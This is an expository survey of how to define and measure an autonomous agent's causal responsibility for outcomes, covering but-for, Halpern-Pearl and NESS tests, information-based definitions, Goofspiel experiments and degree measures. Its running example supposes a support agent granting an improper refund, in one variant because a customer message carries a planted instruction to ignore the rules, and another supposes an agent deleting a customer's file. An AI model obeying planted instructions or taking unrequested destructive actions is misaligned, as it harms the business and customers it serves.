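# Estimating an Autonomous Agent's Causal Responsibility for Outcomes and Using It to Explain Behaviour

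## What causal responsibility means and what is needed to estimate it

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's actions brought about an outcome, whether or not the agent deserves blame for it. Lawyers and philosophers have long used the idea, and it now has practical importance for autonomous agents, which are computer systems that choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Examples include language models that can call software tools and the software that drives a car. An agent may take dozens of actions in one run, often alongside other agents, and when the run ends badly, someone has to work out which action caused the outcome. Researchers do this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if some action had been different.

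Suppose a customer-support agent built on a language model reads a message from a customer demanding a full refund they aren't owed. The agent decides to grant the refund, issues it through the payment system, and writes the customer a confirmation. Which of these four steps is responsible for the mistaken refund?

The decision to issue the refund is a better candidate than the step that issued it, even though that step moved the money. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) discusses a close variant, in which the message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules, and calls it a category error to blame the payment call, which mechanically carries out a decision from one step earlier. If the agent were rerun from just before the call, with its decision already in the conversation, it would almost certainly issue the refund again, but if it were rerun from before the decision, it might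 refuse.

Still, blocking the call would also have stopped the refund, and an engineer designing a safeguard may care more about the call than about the decision. But once the agent had decided, there was no real chance, given its own way of choosing, that it would not make the call. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) separates two easily confused questions: at which step the outcome became inevitable, and which step's own action accounts for the difference in outcome. Here the answer to both is the decision. If the agent often failed to carry out its decisions, the outcome would stay open until the call, while the decision might still account for most of the difference. An investigator would then have to specify which question they were answering.

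### Kinds of responsibility

Who or what is responsible for an outcome also depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* sets out four senses using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story about a drunken sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety, which is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. By drinking every night he was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control them. Courts found him responsible in the sense of liability, meaning that he had to answer for the loss in law. The captain himself said the winter storms were responsible, which is a correct use of the causal sense because it applies to weather as well as to people.

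Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. In Johnson's example, a driver runs a stop sign because of a heart attack. The failure to stop caused the accident, but the driver may deserve no blame. The refund agent's role is to handle complaints within the shop's rules, but the shop will normally be liable. People disagree about whether a language model has the understanding and control that capacity responsibility requires, but we can estimate its causal responsibility without settling that question.

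Courts and legislatures have had to distinguish causation from liability for AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian refund dispute, the airline denied liability for what its website chatbot had told a customer. According to the reasons quoted in Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because the chatbot is part of the airline's website. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can present evidence about causation and foreseeability. So it may be true and relevant that an AI system caused a harm, without liability shifting to the system.

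In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) call responsibility "agentive" when the agent caused the outcome and knew that its actions would, or in some cases could, lead to it. If a mislabelled tool had paid out the refund when the agent was only trying to look up the order, the agent would have caused the payment without that knowledge. Parker and colleagues regard agentive responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which merits praise or blame. They do not formalise moral responsibility because philosophers disagree widely about its criteria.

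Causal responsibility also takes different forms, depending on whose moves are held fixed. In an example from Parker and colleagues, two vehicles reach a junction, both move, and they collide. Each is *passively* responsible because it could have prevented the collision by waiting, given what the other did. An agent is *actively* responsible when its own moves guarantee the outcome whatever the others do. Neither vehicle's moves guaranteed the collision, so neither is actively responsible for it, but a vehicle that never moves is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

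Both forms fail when causes are redundant. If three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, no single man guaranteed the fall by pushing or could have prevented it by stopping, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody was responsible. Parker and colleagues add *contributive* responsibility for such cases. An agent has this responsibility if it belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the group would not have guaranteed it without that agent. Each man qualifies because he and one other man together guaranteed the fall, which the other man alone would not have done. On all three definitions, nobody is responsible for an outcome that would have happened whatever anyone did. Redundancy is also the main difficulty in defining an actual cause, which is an action that caused a particular outcome in a particular run.

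These judgements, like any estimate of responsibility from a record, look back at a completed run. An agent can also look ahead, but with uncertainty about things such as what the others will do. Parker and colleagues say that an agent *anticipates* responsibility for an outcome if it would be responsible under at least one combination of a starting situation it considers possible and a plan by the others. They prove that if every agent follows a plan that could never leave it passively responsible for missing a shared goal, the group achieves the goal whenever it is achievable, even if the agents cannot communicate. The support agent would anticipate responsibility by checking, before it pays a refund, whether it might turn out to have caused an improper one.

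Estimating causal responsibility also concerns a single run. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, draw on Joseph Halpern's distinction between type causality, as in "smoking causes cancer", and actual causality, which concerns a specific event such as one accident. Planted instructions may make support agents grant improper refunds across ten thousand conversations, but in a particular conversation, the agent might have granted the refund anyway because it had misread the date of purchase. The general finding helps a developer decide what to fix, but it doesn't establish what caused the refund in that conversation.

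### Traces, policies and causal models

A trace is the recorded sequence of one run. For the refund, it is τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, a₃, s₄, a₄, y), where each a is an action, each s is the input the agent had when it chose that action, and y is the outcome, which is 1 here because the shop paid. A step is a pair (sᵢ, aᵢ). In the decision step, s₂ is the shop's instructions plus the customer's message, and a₂ is "grant".

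A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule an agent uses to choose an action a based on what it has observed, s. It is usually probabilistic. For example, if π(grant | s₂) were 0.6, the agent would grant the refund six times in ten when faced with exactly this message.

The standard model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it as (S, A, p, r, γ), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of possible actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, r is the expected reward, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the refund example, p(paid | s₃, issue) = 1 if the payment system never fails, and the reward might be the negative of the sum lost. Variants cover agents that see only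 part of the state and several agents acting at once.

A decision process is enough for planning, but not for answering a "what if" question about a particular run. As Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) explain in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the process gives the probability of each possible next state had the agent acted differently, but not which state this run would have reached. They therefore rewrite the process as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which every variable depends on earlier variables and a noise term. All the randomness is in the noise terms, so once they have values, the equations determine the whole trace. For the refund decision D, with a noise term U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the equation could be D = 1 if U < π(grant | s₂), and D = 0 otherwise. The payment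 is then R = D.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding that variable's own equation and leaving every other equation unchanged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). The encyclopedia gives the example of meat cooking on a gas grill with the knob on high. If some outside means forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because an intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. In the refund case, do(R := 0) means blocking the payment, which might change the confirmation but not the agent's decision. *Observing* that no payment went out, by contrast, would be evidence that the agent had refused.

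A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same run, with the same noise, if something had been different. It is written as Y with the change as a subscript. In the refund run, y = 1 and Y<sub>D:=0</sub> = 0, which means the shop would have kept its money if the agent had decided against the refund.

### Computing a counterfactual

That answer was easy because nothing random happened after the decision. In general, the calculation has three steps: inferring the noise from what happened (abduction), changing the action (action), and recomputing everything that follows with the inferred noise (prediction). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual in a structural causal model by these three steps.

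Suppose the agent could have looked up the shop's refund rules when it read the message, and that seeing them would have lowered its chance of granting the refund from 0.6 to 0.1. Would it still have granted this refund?

1. It did grant the refund, so U was below 0.6. Nothing else is known about U, so it may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6 with equal probability.
2. Replace the first action with "read the message and look up the rules".
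3. The agent now grants the refund only if U is below 0.1. The chance of that is 0.1 divided by 0.6, or about 17%.

A fresh run with the rules in view would end in a refund only 10% of the time. The counterfactual probability is higher because the noise inferred from this run favours granting the refund. Without that inference, known as abduction, the calculation would give 10% again. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) makes the general point that omitting abduction yields the probability of an outcome under an intervention, not a counterfactual probability.

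The 17% depends on the assumption that one noise term applies to the decision, whatever the agent has read. No amount of data about the agent's choices could confirm this. If the agent instead has two independent noise terms, one for deciding with the rules in view and one for deciding without them, the recorded decision carries no information about what the agent would have decided in the other case, and the answer is 10%. Both models reproduce every probability in the example. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains that two models can share a graph and behave identically under interventions, yet give different counterfactuals. Triantafyllou and colleagues add that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes.

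The same-run requirement matters just as much for a car. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) concerns models that generate video of what follows a driving action. Given only the history and an alternative action, such a model produces a plausible future. A counterfactual also has to use the footage of what happened next, because the other road users must move as they did in the recording. For example, if a van pulled out in the recorded drive, it must also pull out in the version where the car brakes earlier.

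Randomness also changes what it means to be a cause. Looking up the rules might not have prevented the refund, so we cannot claim that there would have been no refund without the omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis's answer was that one event causally depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. A drop in probability from 0.6 to 0.1 would seem to qualify.

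### Explaining a choice and explaining an outcome

We can ask two questions about the refund run: why did the agent grant the refund, and why did the shop lose the money? The answers can differ, as Beechey and colleagues show with the example of a vehicle that follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction a sign directs the vehicle right, but the route to the left is equally long, so the sign explains the turn and does not affect the distance travelled. Beechey and colleagues also identify predictions as a third thing to explain. The mileage printed on the signs does not influence the vehicle, but it helps an onlooker estimate how much of the journey is left.

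Likewise, a planted instruction may fully explain why the support agent granted the refund without explaining the shop's loss. If the shop's payment system automatically refunds any complaint under $50, and this was one, the shop would have lost the money anyway. Explaining an outcome, unlike explaining a choice, requires checking whether the action affected the outcome.

### The ingredients of an estimate

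Estimating causal responsibility starts from a trace, the record of what happened in a run. Mahale describes every effect as a contrast with the run that happened, so what the trace records limits what anyone can estimate afterwards. If a log keeps the payment call but not the text in the agent's context when it decided, an investigator can tell that a refund went out but can learn little about why.

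An investigator also needs a way to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They can use a structural causal model, or restart the agent itself from a recorded point and run it forward many times. Restarting avoids having to write equations for a language model, but the agent's tools must be safe to use again. Shah uses mocked tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope, because re-running the agent could repeat those effects. In the refund example, each re-run could pay the customer again.

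Estimating responsibility also requires an alternative action for comparison. "Had the agent not granted the refund" is incomplete, since the agent might have refused, offered half, or asked a manager, each with different consequences. We can force a specific alternative or redraw the action from the agent's own policy, which Shah uses as the basis of attribution. This choice can reverse the result. Mahale points out that if a policy always picks the same action, redrawing it shows an effect of exactly zero, even when the step was decisive. The agent's policy nearly always makes the payment call, so redrawing that step changes almost nothing, even though forbidding it would prevent the refund.

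The last requirement is a rule for dividing credit among agents. Suppose large refunds need approval from a second agent, and both agents approve. Reversing either approval would have stopped the payment, so each agent's effect is 1, and the effects add up to 2 for a single refund. The same calculation gives each of the three men at the cliff an effect of zero, even though the car went over.

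## Deciding whether an action was an actual cause

Dividing responsibility for an outcome requires knowing which actions caused it, but there is no agreed definition of an actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a universal mathematical definition as elusive and notes that some authors now argue for keeping several. The best-known candidates are the but-for test used in law, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition for structural causal models, and the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. All three give the same answer when a single action made the difference, but their answers differ when causes are redundant. Each can also give a strange answer when agents choose their actions by watching one another.

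### The but-for test

An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Let A be one or more actions, a the values they took in the run, and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if it happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues give three conditions for A = a to be a but-for cause:

1. In the run, A = a and Y = 1.
2. For some alternative a′, Y<sub>A:=a′</sub> = 0. Later agents respond to the change as their policies dictate.
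3. No smaller set of actions taken from A meets conditions 1 and 2.

Condition 3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, granting a refund and wishing the customer a pleasant day would jointly count as a cause of the shop's loss.

The but-for test fails when two sufficient causes coincide. Suppose a shop pays a refund if either of two agents approves it, so R = max(A₁, A₂), and both approve. Setting either A₁ or A₂ alone to 0 leaves R at 1, so neither approval is a but-for cause, although the two together are. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes the same point with an arsonist's match and a lightning strike, either of which would have burned down the forest.

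Blaming the pair is tolerable when the two approvals played the same part, but often one potential cause produces the outcome before another can, which philosophers call preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The two throws together are a but-for cause, even though Billy's rock never touched the bottle. The same can happen with software agents when two support agents each submit a refund for one ticket, and the payment system pays the first request and rejects the other as a duplicate.

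### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed. They published versions in 2001 and 2005, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified. Under the modified definition, A = a is an actual cause of Y = 1 if it meets these conditions:

1. In the run, A = a and Y = 1.
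2. There is a set W of other variables, which had the values w in the run, and an alternative a′, such that Y<sub>A:=a′, W:=w</sub> = 0.
3. No smaller set taken from A meets conditions 1 and 2.

The fixed facts W = w are the contingency. Together with the alternative a′, they form a *witness*, a description of the altered run that shows that A is a cause. If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. A contingency can fix variables only at values they actually had.

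To apply this to the bottle, we need a model that includes which rocks hit it. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Billy's rock did not hit in the actual run. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whatever else we freeze, because Suzy's rock still hits it. Similarly, the refund request that the payment system paid is a cause of the shop's loss, and the rejected duplicate is not.

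This result depends on the model. If the only variables are the two throws and the state of the bottle, nothing distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, and the definition counts the two throws together as the cause. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because it shifts the dispute to which model better represents the events. In practice, this means that if a log lists two refund requests but not which one the system paid, the definition cannot distinguish between them.

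The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed contingencies that never happened, with extra conditions to limit the problems this caused. Halpern describes an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under those versions, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if a third candidate who receives no votes joins the ballot. This is because we can then imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8. If one of the loser's voters also switched to the third candidate, the winner would only tie. The modified definition excludes this imagined election, so the loser's voters are not causes.

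A drawback of the restriction is that when either approval would have been enough for the refund, only the pair is a cause, and each approval is just part of one. Halpern accepts this, noting that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. He is less sure about a case where two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Only the larger polluter is a cause, because the smaller one's waste makes no difference whatever we freeze, but both would typically count as causes in law. He suggests leaving such cases to measures of degree.

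*CAM* (2026) starts from this definition's three conditions to find which intermediate outputs matter when a team of language-model agents writes software.

### The NESS test

Under Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. Each of the two approvals is sufficient alone, so each is a cause. The idea also underlies the contributive responsibility of the three men at the cliff.

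It is hard to say what counts as "sufficient". In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that this condition does not make the set of conditions any more sufficient, because Pamela dies either way once she has drunk the tea. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop, since Pamela might have been immune or received an antidote.

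Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers by defining sufficiency with structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for an effect if the equation for that effect gives the same result whatever values the remaining variables take. Suppose the equation for Pamela's death refers to the shot and to the poison taking effect while she is alive. The poison never took effect, so Claire's act does not count as a cause of the death. Beckers then proposes a compromise, Counterfactual NESS, which adds to Wright's condition a requirement that the cause made a difference, but one weak enough to handle preemption.

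The NESS and Halpern-Pearl approaches are more similar than their advocates sometimes suggest. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows that a NESS-style definition is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition current at the time, under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

### Agents that react to one another

An agent's action usually depends on what it has seen others do, whereas lightning strikes whether or not someone has dropped a match. If we change an early action, later agents see something different and may act differently. The but-for test allows for these responses, but the Halpern-Pearl definition can hold later actions fixed even when the agents would no longer have chosen them. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in which each approach produces the wrong answer.

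In the poisoned-water example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and follows a policy of poisoning it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Under the but-for test, the first poisoning is not a cause by itself, because without it the assassin would have used the second chance. To save the victim, we must also stop the assassin from using that second chance. The but-for cause is therefore the first poisoning together with the later decision *not* to poison. This seems wrong because leaving the water alone did nothing to kill the victim. The action we have to prevent is a second poisoning, which would have happened only if the water had still been clean.

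An agent that retries failed operations creates the same problem. Suppose it deletes a customer's file, later checks whether the file still exists, and does nothing because the file is gone. If the agent would have deleted the file at the later step if it had still been there, the but-for cause of the loss includes the agent doing nothing at that step.

The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the right answer in the poisoned water example. If we hold fixed the assassin's later inaction, which actually happened, and remove the first poisoning, the victim lives, so the first poisoning alone is the cause. The NESS test gives the same answer, since the poisoned water is sufficient for death without the later inaction.

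In the antidote example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin sees which drink has the antidote and poisons the other. The poison kills the victim unless the antidote is in the same drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

The but-for test works here. If the assassin had poisoned the water, the victim would have lived, so poisoning the wine is a cause. If the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have switched to the water and the victim would still have died, so the bodyguard's choice is not a cause. But the Halpern-Pearl definition counts both actions as causes, because if we hold the assassin's action fixed at poisoning the wine and move the antidote to the wine, the victim lives. The NESS test also counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because poison in the wine is sufficient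 for death only if the antidote is elsewhere.

Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink the bodyguard left unprotected. In the altered run that makes the bodyguard a cause, the assassin has to see the antidote in the wine and poison the wine anyway.

### The appeal to normality

A defender of the Halpern-Pearl definition can reply that we should ignore such a far-fetched run. Halpern's 2008 paper adds a theory of defaults, which are assumptions about what normally happens. His later work with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock ranks possible runs by how normal they are, and an altered run can serve as a witness only if it is at least as normal as the real one.

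The reply works in a related case from Halpern. The assassin, perhaps wanting to make the bodyguard look good, poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already put in an antidote, and the victim survives. All three versions of the definition make the antidote a cause of survival, because the victim dies if we freeze the poisoning and remove the antidote. But that run contradicts the story, in which the assassin would not poison coffee without an antidote. The normality ranking therefore excludes the run, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

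In the water and wine example, the ranking excludes too many runs. The victim survives only if the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, and this assassin always keeps them apart. Every run in which the victim lives is therefore abnormal, including the one that shows the assassin's action to be a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that all three versions of the definition then identify no cause of death, although the assassin's action is arguably one.

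### A definition based on agents' information

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw a requirement from each example. The poisoned water example leads to *counterfactual eligibility*, which requires that an action be part of a cause only if the agent had the same information when choosing it in the real run and in the altered run. This information, called the agent's *information state*, is everything its policy uses to choose an action. The later decision not to poison fails this requirement because the assassin saw poisoned water in the real run but sees clean water in the altered run.

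The antidote example motivates *actual cause-witness minimality*. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only the cause to be as small as possible, while this condition also applies to the contingency. If A is a cause under the contingency W, no smaller selection from the actions in A and W may contain a cause with its own contingency. The bodyguard's choice fails this condition because it needs the assassin's action as its contingency, and that action is already a cause without any contingency.

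Their definition builds both requirements in. It starts from a but-for cause, which is a minimal set of actions, with alternative values, that would have removed the outcome. It then sorts the actions by comparing the real run with the altered one:

- If the agent's information is the same in both runs, the action belongs to the actual cause.
- If the agent's information differs, the action belongs to the contingency.

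In the poisoned-water example, the but-for set contains both of the assassin's moves. The first poisoning is the cause, and holding back later is the contingency. In the antidote example, the set contains only the poisoning of the wine, so the bodyguard's action is not counted as a cause. Unlike the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, this definition allows the contingency to include actions that nobody took. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that causes should be restricted to what actually happened, but contingencies should not.

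The definition still needs a normality ranking to handle cases like Halpern's coffee example. There, the smallest change that kills the victim is to remove the antidote and force the assassin to poison the coffee anyway. The bodyguard's information is the same in both runs, so the definition still counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Triantafyllou and colleagues say that their definition can take a normality ranking in the same way as the Halpern-Pearl definition.

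If a language model's context contains all its earlier actions, changing any one of them changes its information at every later step. A single cause could then include at most one of that agent's actions, and any later ones would have to go into the contingency. That may suit a run in which one early mistake led to the rest, but it seems less suitable when an agent made two independent mistakes, either of which alone would have ruined the task.

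Much of the difference between these definitions is in which altered runs they allow as evidence. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) makes this choice explicit by giving a general definition that takes the set of possible witnesses as a parameter.

### How often the definitions fail in a card game

The assassin examples are artificial, so Triantafyllou and colleagues also measured how often the same problems arise in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two teams of two play, and each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, a prize card is turned up and all four players play a card at once. The team whose cards have the higher total wins points equal to the prize card's value. After N rounds, the team with more points wins the game.

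The two agents under study formed one team and followed fixed rules. One agent tried to match the value of the prize, while the other played its highest card for valuable prizes and its lowest for the rest. The opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers collected 50 traces from games that the agents failed to win and searched for every cause of that failure. They limited each cause and its contingency to four actions in total to keep the results readable.

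The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In one five-round game, every player matched every prize and the result was a 0–0 draw. Under the information-based definition, this draw had 19 combinations of cause and witness, each describing a minimal change that would have won the game. For instance, the first agent could have won by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of its 5.

With N = 6, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In most of these traces, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly counted at least 2 of the 12 as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least 3. By counterfactual eligibility, these actions belonged in contingencies. Most traces had at least 13 causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and at least 4 failed the minimality requirement. But-for causes always meet that requirement because they have no contingencies.

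These errors carry over into estimates of each agent's responsibility. In the worst traces, correcting them changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated the degree. Some corrections mattered much less. For example, enforcing minimality changed the standard Chockler-Halpern degree in only 1 of the 250 traces.

The experiment shows that the definitions often give different answers in ordinary play and that the difference can matter. It doesn't show which definition is right, since Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed the two requirements themselves and did not ask people to judge the games. They also assumed they knew every player's policy and all the noise, and used one family of causal models, Gumbel-Max, to work out what would have happened.

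### The cost of checking

To check whether an action is a but-for cause, we recompute the run once for each alternative action. The Halpern-Pearl definition also requires us to search for a suitable contingency, and there may be a great many candidates. When we test one action in a run of 40, there are 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, ways to choose which of the other 39 to hold fixed.

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single action is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. We can verify a given contingency quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the suspected cause is a set of actions, we must also show that no smaller part of the set is enough. The problem is then Dᵖ-complete, which means that it combines a search for something that exists with a proof that something else does not. Deciding causes is harder under the older definitions because they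 require the outcome to persist under many combinations of restored values. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the 2001 definition and D₂ᵖ-complete for the 2005 one, a level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty.

These are worst-case results, and limiting the size of causes makes the search much smaller. If cause and contingency together may contain at most four actions, as in the Goofspiel study, a 40-action run has 102,090 sets to consider. Each set still needs a test for every combination of alternative actions, which is easy for a card game but takes a lot of compute if every test means running a language model again. Triantafyllou and colleagues searched exhaustively and say that harder domains will need more scalable methods.

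### Simultaneous and continuous action

Several newer definitions cover agents that act simultaneously. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) turn a structural causal model into a game in which each agent's moves are the possible values of its variable. They prove that a group's actions caused an outcome, in the modified Halpern-Pearl sense, exactly when the group had a strategy for avoiding it while the other agents acted as the causal model prescribes.

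Their example is a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that can brake. With an obstacle ahead, the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and the car does not crash. The signal and the braking are both but-for causes of the safe outcome, because switching off either device would have led to a crash. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledges that the method needs deterministic models with finitely many values and no cycles, so it cannot represent two agents that depend on each other. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use counterfactual dependence to attribute a share of responsibility to each agent in games that have both chance and simultaneous moves.

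*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (Karimian, 2025) treats the agents' joint moves as the causes. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which earlier definitions assumed that agents take turns. When agents move simultaneously, a run may contain several separate chains of moves, each sufficient for the outcome. Karimian separates these chains and reduces each to the moves necessary for the outcome. An agent is causally responsible if its contribution was necessary in at least one chain, a condition similar to the NESS test.

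Continuous change raises a different problem because an action may take effect long after it happens. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) gives the example of a power plant whose core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at second 5, and the core starts warming by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at second 15, and the rate rises to 100 degrees a second. Someone measures the radiation at second 20, the core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22, and the pipe is repaired at second 26.

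The last action before that moment is the radiation measurement, which had no effect on the temperature. Khan and colleagues instead look for the action that established the conditions under which the core reached 1,000 degrees. Those conditions were both a ruptured pipe and a failed cooling system. They were met only once the cooling system failed, so Khan and colleagues call that failure the primary cause.

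The ordinary but-for test can also fail when the backup cause comes before the real one, unlike Billy's rock, which arrived after Suzy's. If the repair had come at second 40 instead, the ruptured pipe alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees by second 35, even without the cooling failure. Khan and colleagues' modified test replaces both the primary cause and any such preempted contributors with actions that do nothing. They show that either the outcome no longer occurs or the remaining sequence of actions becomes impossible to carry out.

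## Measuring degrees of responsibility and dividing them among agents

The definitions of an actual cause classify actions as causes or non-causes but don't measure how much each one contributed. A degree of responsibility measures that contribution on a scale from 0 to 1. Some measures capture how close an action came to deciding the outcome alone, while others divide a fixed total among the agents. An agent can score higher than its partner on one measure and lower on another.

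### How close an action came to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. An action is *pivotal* when the outcome already depends on it, so its degree is 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

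Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, but if five of them had switched sides, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining supporters could have changed the result by switching too. N is therefore 5, and every voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, N is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In a 1001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501.

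These degrees need not sum to 1, so they are not shares of a total. They add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the 11–0 one. In the bottle example they add up to 1/2, because Suzy's degree is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Suzy's degree is below 1 because Billy's throw was a backup, which we have to remove before her throw becomes pivotal.

The two companies that polluted the river also have different degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern based the degree on the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows contingencies that never happened. The company that dumped 100 kilograms was pivotal, so its degree is 1. If it could have dumped 50 kilograms instead, the other company's 60 kilograms would have determined whether the fish died, so the other company's degree is 1/2.

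### Agents that take many actions

During a long run, an agent may contribute several actions to one cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) write the Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility in a form that covers this case. For each combination of a cause and a contingency, let k be the total number of actions in both, and let m be the number of the agent's actions in the cause. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest m/k across these combinations.

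Because only the largest value counts, the degree does not depend on how many causes the agent takes part in. Baier, Klatt and colleagues point out in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) that such a measure ranks something that mattered in one group of three above something that mattered in hundreds of groups of four.

An agent can also lower its degree of responsibility by planning more mistakes. The assassin in the poisoned-water example has a degree of 1/2 because the contingency includes the later decision not to poison. An assassin with no backup plan has a degree of 1. An agent that deletes a customer's file and would have retried if the deletion had failed has half the degree of one that would have tried only once.

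Triantafyllou and colleagues reply with a family of weighted averages. If c runs over every combination of a cause and its witness, and b<sub>c</sub> is the weight we give to that combination, the agent's degree is

Σ b<sub>c</sub> (m<sub>c</sub> / k<sub>c</sub>) / Σ b<sub>c</sub>

Here k<sub>c</sub> leaves out the agent's own actions in the contingency, so both assassins now have a degree of 1. The weights can be equal across distinct causes, equal across all combinations, or larger for changes that would have improved the result more.

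The new formula can reverse a ranking. In the five-round Goofspiel game that ended in a 0–0 draw, the first agent's Chockler-Halpern degree is 1 and the second agent's is 1/2. If all 19 combinations count equally, the first agent's degree drops to 0.32 and the second agent's rises to 0.61. The first agent had two ways to win the game alone, each needing a single change. The second agent needed to change its opening card and depart from its usual rules once later in the game, but it could have done this in seven ways. Unlike the new formula, the Chockler-Halpern degree halves the value of each of those seven ways because of the later card.

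Equal weights also make the degree close to a share. In the 11–0 election, any six of the eleven voters form a cause, and each voter belongs to 252 of these 462 groups, which gives a degree of 1/11. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter is a cause alone and has a degree of 1/6. So a voter who could have overturned the result alone drops from 1 to 1/6. That number is sensible for splitting a bill, but it hides the fact that changing this one vote would have been enough, which may be what an engineer most wants to know.

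Correcting the list of causes in the Goofspiel experiment changed some of these degrees more than others. The Chockler-Halpern degree was the most sensitive to actions that had been listed as part of a cause but belonged in a contingency. It was the least sensitive to non-minimal causes, probably because it depends only on the combination that gives the agent its highest score.

### The Shapley value

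The standard way to divide a total among contributors is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. It starts with a function v that assigns a value to every *coalition*, meaning every possible group of agents. Imagine that the agents join a coalition one at a time, in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which v rises when that agent joins. For agent i among n agents, it is

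Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

where the sum covers every coalition J that does not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of J have joined before i does. The agents' values always add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).

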